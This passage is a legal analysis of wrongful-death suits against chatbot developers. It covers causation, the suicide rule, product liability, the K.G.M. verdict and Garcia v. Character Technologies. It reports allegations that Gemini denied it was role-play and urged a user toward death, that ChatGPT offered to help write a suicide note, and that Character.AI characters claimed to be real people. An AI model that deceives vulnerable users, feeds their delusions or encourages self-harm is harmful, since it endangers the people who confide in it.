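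The date when Gemini's behaviour changed is less certain than the complaint suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports the family's allegation that Gemini changed after the man began talking to it by voice. It allegedly spoke as though it were deflecting asteroids and took on a persona he had never requested. But on 25 August, almost two weeks later, Gemini was still reminding him that it was an AI. Daily Citizen calls this Gemini's first interaction with him, although the complaint describes earlier ones, so the log the Journal analysed may not include the first weeks, which would show whether he or Gemini started the romance.

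Stephen N R's *‘My Love, My King’* gives the Journal's count of the man's messages with Gemini as more than 4,700, or about 120 a day if they ran from 25 August to 2 October. Over the same period, he quit his job as an executive and, as his father put it, went "dark on me". The timing supports the family's case, but it would also fit an illness that was driving him to use Gemini more.

The match between Gemini's replies and Jonathan's actions is the strongest part of the family's case. Gemini allegedly gave him the address of a real storage facility, a room number and a door code, and he went there. These details are too specific to have come from a divorce or an undiagnosed illness. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Jargon that finding a real building there strengthened Jonathan's belief, whereas an empty lot might have broken it. Jonathan reported at least the first trip to Gemini,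 so location data from his phone would help confirm it.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini identified itself as an AI and repeatedly directed Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis line, though it acknowledges that the company's models are not perfect. A Google representative also described the conversation as fantasy role-play, according to the Miami Herald. The family alleges that Jonathan asked Gemini whether it was a role-playing experience, and that it replied "No".

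The log partly supports both sides. The Journal found that Gemini tried to break the fantasy at least 12 times and sent seven hotline messages, one apparently after he had died. The Miami Herald reports the family's allegation that Gemini offered no help when he wrote that he was terrified of dying. That may be true of its immediate reply, but Gemini did refer him to a hotline in their final conversation, having urged him earlier that day towards what it called "the finish line".

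It is much harder to tell what a safer Gemini would have changed. According to Beck's *The Rabbit Hole*, Google says in its motion to dismiss that Gemini once tried to end the conversation over concerns for his safety, and that he replied that it had misunderstood him. Google could argue that Gemini gave him plenty of safe replies and he rejected them. The family could answer that Gemini kept returning to the fantasy, including at least four times in his last four hours, so nobody knows what he would have done if it had consistently refused. He had also written about his fear of dying and his worries for his family, which suggests that he had not fully made up his mind.

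An earlier intervention might have had a better chance. The family alleges that Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. Edelson said in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) that it was unclear whether any human reviewer had seen the most alarming conversations. In early September Jonathan still had his job and saw his father at work, so other people could have helped him if Gemini had dropped the romance then. But he might also have moved to another chatbot. The family's expert would need to choose a date and a specific safer response, and explain why Jonathan would probably have accepted it.

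An expert may never have to establish whether the chatbot harmed Jonathan, because Google has asked the judge to dismiss the case. Google filed its final brief supporting the motion in July 2026, and the judge had not ruled when Beck described the motion. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model can't be the "hazard" in an injury claim. If the judge accepts this argument, the case could end before anyone examines Jonathan's medical records.

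## Meeting the legal test of causation when the harm is the user's own act

Even if a jury decides that Jonathan Gavalas would still be alive had Gemini replied differently, Google could argue that he alone was responsible for his death because he ended his own life. For much of the twentieth century, most American judges would have accepted that argument. Judges are less willing to accept it now, but nobody knows how willing a California court will be when a family sues a chatbot developer.

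### But-for causation and substantial factors

The basic legal test is but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The conduct need not be the only cause or even the main one. If a man would have survived the night without his depression, without his divorce or without the chatbot's replies, all three are but-for causes of his death.

Under the but-for test, two people can both escape liability when the conduct of either would have been enough to cause the harm. In the textbook example, two people start fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have destroyed it alone, so neither is a but-for cause. California avoids this result by asking whether each person's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

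Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) for the substantial factor test. A 12-year-old boy had drowned at a lake while in another family's care. The jurors found the family negligent but did not find that the negligence was the "proximate cause" of his death. The California Supreme Court thought the phrase had probably misled them and told judges to ask jurors instead whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

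California's substantial factor test still includes the but-for test in most cases. The standard jury instruction requires only that a substantial factor be more than remote or trivial, but judges can add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The exception is for multiple causes that would each have been enough to produce the harm alone.

| How the causes combined | Were the replies a but-for cause? | Can a jury find them a substantial factor? |
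|---|---|---|
| The death required both the illness and the replies | Yes | Yes |
| Either alone would have led to the death at about the same time | No | Yes, as with the two fires |
| The illness alone would have led to the death, but the replies alone would not | No | No |

The exception probably won't help many families, because they would have to show that the chatbot's replies would have been enough without the illness. The top row is more promising, since suicide usually has several causes that act together.

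A family faces a particular difficulty if its main complaint is that the chatbot failed to get help. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a man sued over his wife's death from cancer, which he said her doctor should have found earlier. The appeal court rejected the part of the claim covering the period when she would probably have died even with proper treatment. By the same reasoning, a family that proved a 30 per cent chance that an alert to the parents would have saved their son would lose on that allegation, because it would need to prove a chance above 50 per cent.

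### The suicide rule and its exceptions

Under the traditional rule, suicide is a superseding cause as a matter of law, so the judge ends the case without asking a jury. In *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab* (1930), a typical case from Washington state, a taxi badly injured Harvey Arsnow, who killed himself shortly after his injury trial ended without a verdict. His widow sued the taxi company and lost because she could not show that he had acted in delirium or frenzy, or from an uncontrollable impulse that his injuries had caused.

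Judges gradually recognised other exceptions. A hospital or jail can be liable for a suicide because it has a special relationship with the people in its care. Someone who deliberately torments another person can be liable if the victim then dies by suicide. The newest and broadest exception covers suicides that the defendant should have foreseen, but not every state accepts it.

California's exception for intentional wrongdoing comes from *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 decision of the California Court of Appeal. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends, relatives and business associates to humiliate him, and that he became disturbed and killed himself. The judges suspected that the old rule came from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who treated suicide as a felony. Suicide has never been a crime in California,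 so they felt free to reconsider the rule. They decided that someone who intentionally causes serious distress is liable if that distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, even if the victim "knew what he was doing" and nobody could have predicted it.

A long series of messages aimed at one person resembles the campaign against Tate, but the families suing OpenAI mostly allege that ChatGPT flattered and comforted people to keep them talking, not that the company wanted to make them miserable. *Tate* kept most of the old rule for merely negligent defendants, so they would not be liable if the victim understood the act and was able to stop himself.

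The remaining exception is for an uncontrollable impulse, which the California Court of Appeal treated as a form of insanity in *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978). Lawyers for Gavalas or Stein-Erik Soelberg could argue that delusions had destroyed the man's ability to choose. This would be harder to argue for someone who calmly discussed a plan over several weeks, and the conversation log that helps prove the chatbot's encouragement might also show the user weighing the decision.

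A more recent California case gives families a simpler argument. Jeffrey Green killed himself at a drug rehabilitation centre shortly after writing that he would be suicidal if he left. The centre's psychologist had assessed him as not suicidal but placed him under observation. The centre appealed the jury's finding of negligence because the judge had refused to instruct the jurors on superseding cause. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient's suicide* (2026), the appeal court ruled in 2021 that the jury had necessarily found the suicide foreseeable when it found negligence, and that a foreseeable suicide could not be a superseding cause.

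If that reasoning applied to chatbots, a family that proved negligence would usually defeat the superseding cause defence as well. OpenAI would probably reply that a treatment centre takes responsibility for its patients, whereas a chatbot company has millions of users it has never met. The dispute would then be whether the company owed the user any duty to guard against suicide.

### Counselling, a song and text messages

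OpenAI's best California precedent on duty is probably *Nally v. Grace Community Church*. Kenneth Nally, who suffered from depression, killed himself in 1979 after pastors at his church had counselled him. His parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. In 1988 the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer people to professionals, even when suicide is foreseeable. It reasoned that foreseeing the danger did not by itself create a duty, that the pastors had no control over Nally comparable to a hospital's, and that the fear of lawsuits might stop people from offering help.

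Like Nally, a user who confides in ChatGPT for months is describing his despair to a listener with no medical licence. But the Nallys mainly complained that the pastors did too little, while the families suing OpenAI also allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and helped with it. The concern about discouraging volunteers is also less persuasive when the defendant is a company that sells subscriptions. *Nally* therefore helps OpenAI more against the allegation that ChatGPT should have alerted someone than against the allegation that it validated a suicide plan.

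In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old blamed his suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's songs, which their son had been listening to that evening. A California appeal court upheld the dismissal of their suit, largely on free speech grounds, but it also held that the death was not a reasonably foreseeable result of releasing a record. The judges contrasted the case with *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station was held liable for a fatal crash after its live contest sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and was not interacting with any particular listener.

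This contrast helps the families, because a chatbot tailors each reply to what one user has just written and may also have stored notes about him, whereas a song is the same for everyone who hears it. The *McCollum* judges might well have seen several months of private, responsive conversations differently. Still, the man who died in *Weirum* was a motorist who had not chosen to take part in the contest, so the case does not show that live encouragement makes someone liable for a listener's suicide.

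The closest case about private messages is a criminal case, *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Conrad Roy killed himself in Massachusetts in July 2014, after his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, then 17, had spent weeks encouraging him to do so by text. They had seldom met in person. The trial judge found that Roy had broken off his attempt, that Carter told him by phone to go through with it, and that she did nothing to get help. He convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, relying on that call rather than the earlier texts. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, reasoning that her pressure had overcome what remained of Roy's will to live.

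*Carter* shows that a court can treat words alone as the cause of a suicide, even under the stricter criminal standard of proof. It also suggests that lawyers should look in a chatbot log for a moment when the user hesitated and the chatbot urged him on. A complete log would be better evidence than the prosecutors had in *Carter*, since they relied on Carter's own later description of the phone call. The comparison is weaker on blame, because Carter knew what was happening that night, while a chatbot's developers may never have seen the conversation. A civil case would therefore have to focus on what the developers did earlier.

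### Scott v. Amazon

The strongest recent precedent for families suing AI developers is *Scott v. Amazon.com*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided on 19 February 2026. Four people aged between 17 and 27 had killed themselves using a product they bought on Amazon. Their families allege that the company had known since 2018 that people were buying the product for this purpose, that it kept recommending items that would help with a suicide, and that it deleted reviews by bereaved relatives warning other customers. A lower appeal court had relied on *Arsnow* to end the case.

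The Washington Supreme Court reinstated the families' claims and held that suicide is not automatically a superseding cause. It drew on an earlier case in which a hospital knew a patient was suicidal. It makes little sense to excuse a company because a suicide occurred if the company knew about that risk and had a duty to guard against it. The court left it to a jury to decide whether these deaths were foreseeable.

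The majority did not overrule *Arsnow* but found that it did not control this case. Justice Mungia, who agreed with the result, would have abolished the suicide rule. He argued that people who end their lives act under duress from overwhelming pain, so their choice is not legally "voluntary". He added that jurors could still assign them part of the fault. Justice González focused on Amazon's recommendation system. He saw no difference between recommending the items together online and putting them on the same shelf, and thought the families' allegations, if proved, could amount to recklessness or even intent.

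Three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeal court for the western states, cited *Scott* when it revived a similar suit against Amazon. Other states may not follow. In December, Fisher (2026) reported in Legal Newsline that the Alabama Supreme Court had barred suits against a local company over the deaths of people who used a similar product to kill themselves.

In one respect, the plaintiffs suing OpenAI have a better case on foreseeability than the Amazon families, because Adam Raine allegedly told ChatGPT about his own suicide attempts, whereas Amazon allegedly knew that some of its customers were suicidal. But a court would have to decide whether telling an automated system means that OpenAI knew too. The cases also differ because ChatGPT supplied words rather than a directly lethal physical product like the one Amazon sold. *Scott* was decided under Washington law,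 so it doesn't bind a California judge. It is also a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and nobody has yet proved that Amazon's conduct caused the deaths.

### Misuse, terms of use and shared fault

OpenAI blames Adam's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. It is not extraordinary for a distressed teenager to confide in a chatbot. OpenAI had rules about self-harm by July 2022, so it would struggle to argue that it never expected such conversations. The Washington Supreme Court held that Amazon could raise misuse as a defence later, but that it was not a reason to dismiss the case.

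In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, and warned users not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth. Jay Edelson responded for the family that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to behave. The family can also point out that the ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests OpenAI had anticipated such use. Breaking a contract does not make someone the sole cause of his own death, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. The terms may therefore matter more when a jury divides fault than when it decides whether OpenAI was at fault.

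California's comparative fault rules let a jury assign each party a percentage of the fault. The jury in Jeffrey Green's case assigned 65 per cent to the rehabilitation centre and 35 per cent to Green, and set the damages at $3.9 million. If the jury had not already reduced that figure for his share, his mother would receive about $2.5 million. A developer might find such a result easier to obtain than a complete victory, because jurors can hold the company responsible and still recognise that the user made choices. They would compare a 16-year-old's conduct with that of a careful person of his age. Comparative fault is generally no defence if the defendant intended the harm.

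When other people are also at fault, the amount a developer owes in California depends on the type of loss. Suppose a jury in a negligence case awards a family $1 million for financial losses and $9 million for the loss of their son, and assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the developer, 35 per cent to the son and 25 per cent to a therapist. The developer would owe 40 per cent of the $9 million, or $3.6 million. It could also have to pay up to 65 per cent of the $1 million, or $650,000, because California lets the family collect financial losses, minus the son's share, from any one party at fault. The maximum total would be $4.25 million. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to present evidence that other people ignored Adam, even if that evidence would not clear the company.

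OpenAI has also disputed foreseeability in a case about harm to others. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. As in the suicide cases, the company says the harm came from someone else's decision. Its argument depends heavily on what the gunman told ChatGPT, because someone planning to attack strangers has an obvious reason to hide the plan, while several of the people who died by suicide allegedly stated their intentions openly.

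### How judges screen expert evidence

A plaintiff may need one expert to explain how the model behaved, another to establish that such behaviour can cause harm, and a third to assess what happened to the particular user. The judge must admit each expert's testimony before jurors can hear it. Federal judges follow the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, the Bendectin case. They consider whether the expert's method is testable, how often it errs, whether it has passed peer review and whether other specialists accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rules have stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the requirements for admission.

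California's state courts, where most of the ChatGPT suits are pending, follow *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012) on expert testimony. A small dental implant company claimed that a failed clinical trial had cost it up to $1 billion in profits. Its expert assumed it would have become one of the world's leading implant makers, and the California Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to exclude his testimony as speculation. Under *Sargon*, a judge checks whether an expert's evidence and reasoning can support the conclusion, but doesn't decide which side's expert is more convincing. The appeal court in *Cooper v. Takeda* found that the trial judge had overstepped that role.

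An expert who replayed a conversation hundreds of times could probably satisfy either standard, since others could repeat the test and estimate its error rate. General causation is riskier for plaintiffs. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. The experts in that case had relied partly on tumours in infant mice to explain an electrician's lung cancer. A judge might find a similar gap if an expert used experiments on everyday disputes to conclude that sycophancy causes suicide.

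### The K.G.M. trial

A social media case is the closest any jury has come to these questions. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley, said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. She sued YouTube, TikTok, Snap and Instagram's owner, Meta. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court was managing hundreds of similar cases together and chose hers as a bellwether, an early trial that helps both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

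The companies tried to exclude 11 expert witnesses. In September 2025 Kuhl applied *Sargon* and allowed 10 of them to testify (Clough, 2025, *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm*). She also said a jury would have to decide whether a company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether that design or operation was a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's injury. The jury could not hold a company liable for allowing particular content to appear.

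In November Kuhl refused to end the case before trial. According to her ruling in *Christina Arlington Smith vs TikTok Inc* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025), K.G.M. had testified that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, that endless scrolling on TikTok interfered with her sleep, and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression. One of her experts, Dr Bagot, had concluded that such features could cause the kinds of harm she described.

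TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that K.G.M. already had mental health problems before she used the app. Kuhl replied that jurors could decide whether TikTok had made them worse. Snap pointed to many other documented causes, but Kuhl thought that K.G.M.'s use of Snapchat, together with expert testimony that its features could cause such harm, was enough for a jury to find Snap liable. This was a lenient way to move from general to specific causation. If Judge Ethan Schulman took the same approach in the ChatGPT cases, a plaintiff with admissible expert testimony on general causation would have a good chance of reaching a jury.

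The companies also argued that warnings would have made no difference, because K.G.M. and her mother had not read the terms of service. Kuhl was not persuaded, because the plaintiff's expert had recommended large, prominent warnings rather than text in the terms. The mother had testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known the dangers. Such testimony helps a plaintiff, though parents may find it easy to say this in hindsight.

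TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The jurors did not have to find that social media was the only cause of her problems, or even the largest. They awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). They also found that the companies should have warned users of the danger, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026).

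Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl for a new trial or for a judgment in their favour despite the verdict (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). She refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July and will submit their detailed arguments later.

The second Los Angeles trial would have combined the cases of two teenagers, S.J., 16, and K.D.B., 18, who blamed social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported that the two sides argued before trial over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm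 Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap was finalising its own settlement by 2 November, so no second jury tested the causal argument.

A federal trial in Oakland was less relevant to causation. Four states were suing Meta mainly under consumer protection laws, and the jury would only advise the judge (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The same month, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and many states over child safety (*AG Brown announces largest Big Tech settlement in history*, 2026). The settlement does not show that Instagram harmed any particular child.

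### From social media to chatbots

The K.G.M. verdict shows that a jury can hold a company liable for mental harm that had several causes, even when the plaintiff was already struggling. But K.G.M. is alive, so the jurors did not have to decide whether a user's suicide relieves a company of liability, which is the hardest question in many of the ChatGPT cases.

The exposure was also different, because autoplay and endless scroll work in much the same way for every user, while a chatbot writes different replies to each person. An expert can study autoplay or endless scroll in one group and apply the results fairly directly to another. The families suing over chatbots object to particular kinds of reply, so they would need experts who could connect research on those replies with one user's log. Researchers have also studied social media and mental health for well over a decade, while research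 on chatbots is much newer and includes very little on suicide.

Kuhl required the plaintiffs to separate the effects of a platform's design from those of other people's posts. In a chatbot case, the developer's own model wrote the disputed replies, so the plaintiffs may not have to do this. That could make causation easier to explain to a jury, but it also leads to different arguments about free speech and Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

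Schulman does not have to follow Kuhl's rulings, because both are trial judges, and a jury's verdict is not a precedent. The appeals by Meta and YouTube could matter more, because a published opinion from the appeal court on expert evidence or on what counts as a substantial factor would bind every trial judge in California, including Schulman.

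## Choosing the legal claim and answering the defences

K.G.M. won her social media case on negligence. The jury had no product liability claim to decide because Judge Kuhl had dismissed those claims in 2023, ruling that social media platforms were not products in the legal sense. The families suing OpenAI could lose their product claims in the same way, so their lawyers have based several claims on the same facts.

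| Claim | What the plaintiff must show, besides causation | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a design defect | The chatbot is a product with a defective design | No need to prove carelessness | Developers say a chatbot is a service |
| Failure to warn | The developer gave no adequate warning of a risk that it knew about or could have known about | A warning is cheap and leaves the model unchanged | Someone must have been likely to act on the warning |
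| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and was careless | It applies to products and services alike | Courts may find no duty to prevent a suicide |
| Negligence based on an assisted suicide statute | The developer broke the statute | Legislators have already defined the wrong | The statute requires a deliberate act |

### Two tests for a defective design

The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can rely on either. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Jurors judge this from their own experience. Under the risk-benefit test, they weigh the danger of the design against its benefits, and consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost.

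The consumer expectation test suits the simplest version of the Raines' case. Most people would not expect a homework helper to offer to write a suicide note with a 16-year-old, as the family alleges ChatGPT did, and jurors don't need an expert to tell them why. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a car crash case, the court limited this test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience. OpenAI could argue that nobody has a settled expectation of how a chatbot should answer a suicidal person after several hundred messages. Even the clinicians OpenAI consulted disagreed about roughly a quarter of replies.

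The risk-benefit test gives plaintiffs an unusual advantage. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This puts the burden on the side with the evidence, since OpenAI has the test results and knows what each safeguard would have cost. The test compares designs, so OpenAI can't win just by showing that millions of people find ChatGPT useful.

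The developer could still win if the proposed alternative had serious drawbacks. Mathias Habib's father, for example, says ChatGPT should have sent an emergency alert. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in one week and 1,500 of them are planning suicide. A classifier that caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the others would send 1,200 justified alerts and about 5,000 mistaken ones. Many jurors would accept 5,000 awkward conversations to reach 1,200 teenagers in danger. They might hesitate if some of the alerts went to violent parents, or if teenagers stopped confiding in anyone once they knew about the system.

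### Warnings, carelessness and assisted suicide

A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the developer knew, or could have known, when the person was using the product. The most obvious missing warning is that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which OpenAI disclosed in August 2025. If its staff had known this a year earlier, the company would find it hard to explain why it told nobody. The plaintiff would have difficulty showing that the warning would have changed anything, because a suicidal teenager might ignore it. The claim is more convincing when a parent could have acted on the warning.

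General disclaimers may not protect a developer, because a warning that a chatbot can get facts wrong does not prepare people for one that agrees with their delusions. Such warnings did help OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over ChatGPT's false statement that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company, partly because the warnings made it unreasonable to treat the statement as fact.

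Negligence is the safest claim if a judge decides that a chatbot is not a product. It also makes the allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4o directly relevant, since the jury has to judge how the company behaved. But the plaintiff needs to show what a careful developer would have done, which is hard in a new industry with few settled practices. In *Walters* the judge rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to make errors was negligent in itself. OpenAI can also cite *Nally*, the case about the church counsellors, to argue that it had no duty to prevent a suicide.

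California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. In a civil case, breaking such a statute creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. Some of the alleged replies fit the statute's wording very well, but the word "deliberately" is a serious obstacle. In *In re Ryan N.* (2001), a California appeal court required active and intentional participation in the events leading to a suicide. ChatGPT is not a person who can commit a crime, no plaintiff has alleged that an OpenAI employee wanted a particular user to die, and knowing that some users are suicidal does not amount to deliberately encouraging one of them.

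### Product or service

Judges have usually been reluctant to treat software as a product, according to *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a note on the Garcia case by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The traditional definition covers tangible goods, such as cars and water heaters. A chatbot is intangible, its developer keeps changing it, and it writes a different answer for each user, which makes it look more like a service, such as tutoring, than a manufactured good.

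Judges have also refused to treat ideas as products in a long line of cases. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the book's contents were not a product, because strict liability for ideas could discourage people from publishing them. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

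The families respond that strict liability exists for situations like theirs, in which one company designs the system, sells access to millions of people who can't inspect it, and is in the best position to make it safer. The tangible-goods rule also has exceptions, since American law can treat electricity as a product.

A judge can treat some parts of ChatGPT as a product without treating all of it as one. In a 2022 case against Lyft, a Florida judge found that the company's app was a product because the plaintiff blamed the app itself, rather than any ideas in it, for distracting a driver who hit him. Under that approach, ChatGPT's memory or lack of age checks could be a product defect even if its advice could not. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is entirely a service, the strict liability claims will fail, but the families could continue with their negligence claims.

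### What Megan Garcia alleged

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered most of these questions in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), when she ruled on the motions to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and they were never proved at trial.

Garcia alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. He talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen. The characters imitated stammering and typing, and many insisted they were real people. Some of the conversations were sexual. Sewell became withdrawn, left his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a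 mood disorder, but did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and asked the Daenerys character what it would think if he could come home right now. It replied, "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later.

Neither of them mentioned suicide in those last messages, so a developer could argue that the messages read like ordinary romantic fiction. But he had previously told the same character that he would "keep living and trying to get back to you". A system that considered the earlier conversation might have recognised what he meant. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the chatbots had a memory that captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids". If that is accurate, the company could carry information from one conversation to the next and could have used it for safety.

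### What Conway decided

Conway dismissed one of Garcia's claims and let the others continue.

| Claim | Defendants' objection | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Character.AI is a service | Kept, as far as it concerns defects in the app |
| Negligence | They had no special relationship with Sewell | Kept, because they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
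| Failure to warn | Garcia did not allege that she supervised his technology use or read warnings | Kept, because she alleged that she would have stopped him using the app |
| Negligence based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online in front of a child under 16 | She did not allege any simulated sexual activity | Kept, because neither side had argued the point properly |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | The alleged deception did not harm Sewell | Kept, because he allegedly believed the characters were real |
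| Unjust enrichment | He received premium features in return | Kept, because the judge could not yet say whether that was a fair exchange for his money and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous or directed at Garcia | Dismissed |

In her negligence claim, Garcia argued that the company had a duty to Sewell because it controlled the app. Conway found no authority for that, since Florida judges usually require something like a hospital's physical custody of a patient. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions. This makes the ruling less useful in California, where the *Nally* court held that foreseeing a suicide does not by itself create a duty.

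Conway's most influential step was to separate the app from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are content. She also complained that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made the characters seem human. Conway treated this second group of complaints as being about design choices. She ruled that Character.AI was a product for claims about such choices, even if the conversations ultimately harmed Sewell, because the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

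Conway's reasoning works well for age checks, because a jury could decide, without judging anything the characters wrote, that the app should have excluded a 14-year-old. It works less well for human mannerisms, because a chatbot seems human mainly through its words. Almost any harmful sentence depends on some choice in the model's design, so if Conway's reasoning covered every such choice, the exception for ideas would protect very little. She did not have to decide how far her reasoning extends, because the claims needed only to be plausible.

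### Google's position

Google argued that it had only invested in Character Technologies, the company behind the app, and supplied it with computing services. It said that it had not made or distributed the app, and had neither known of nor substantially assisted any wrongdoing. Garcia answered that the app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the underlying technology at Google. They had wanted to release their LaMDA model in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. In 2024 Google rehired both men as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model.

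Conway thought that using similar technology would not be enough to make Google liable. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed the original model and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. If so, Google might have made a component of a defective product. Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and she inferred that Google might have known because its internal research had covered the dangers of its own models.

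That inference was enough for a complaint but would have been open to challenge at trial, because Google may have known that LaMDA could mislead users without knowing what Character Technologies had done to make its app safe. After the ruling, a Google spokesman said the companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

The two founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway let Garcia gather evidence on that question, and the founders were still disputing it in December 2025, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

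### How the case ended

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to KEYT. The parties kept the terms private, CBS News reported.

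The settlement was still pending in February, when a law firm asked for a share of the fees. The case was reportedly dismissed with prejudice in October, which prevents Garcia from bringing the same claims again. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that month. Plaintiffs in other cases can cite Conway's reasoning, but it does not bind other judges. No jury considered whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

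### The First Amendment defence

Character Technologies' broadest defence was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims. It argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. In a footnote, she added that a chatbot is not a person and has no such rights of its own.

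The company then had to show that the characters' replies were speech. It compared them with video game characters and social media posts, but Conway found that it had not explained why words put together by a language model express anything. She cited an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

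The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. Conway left open whether the replies lacked the human intent needed for speech, and the company could have raised the question again with more evidence. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* incorrectly says she found that they did. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

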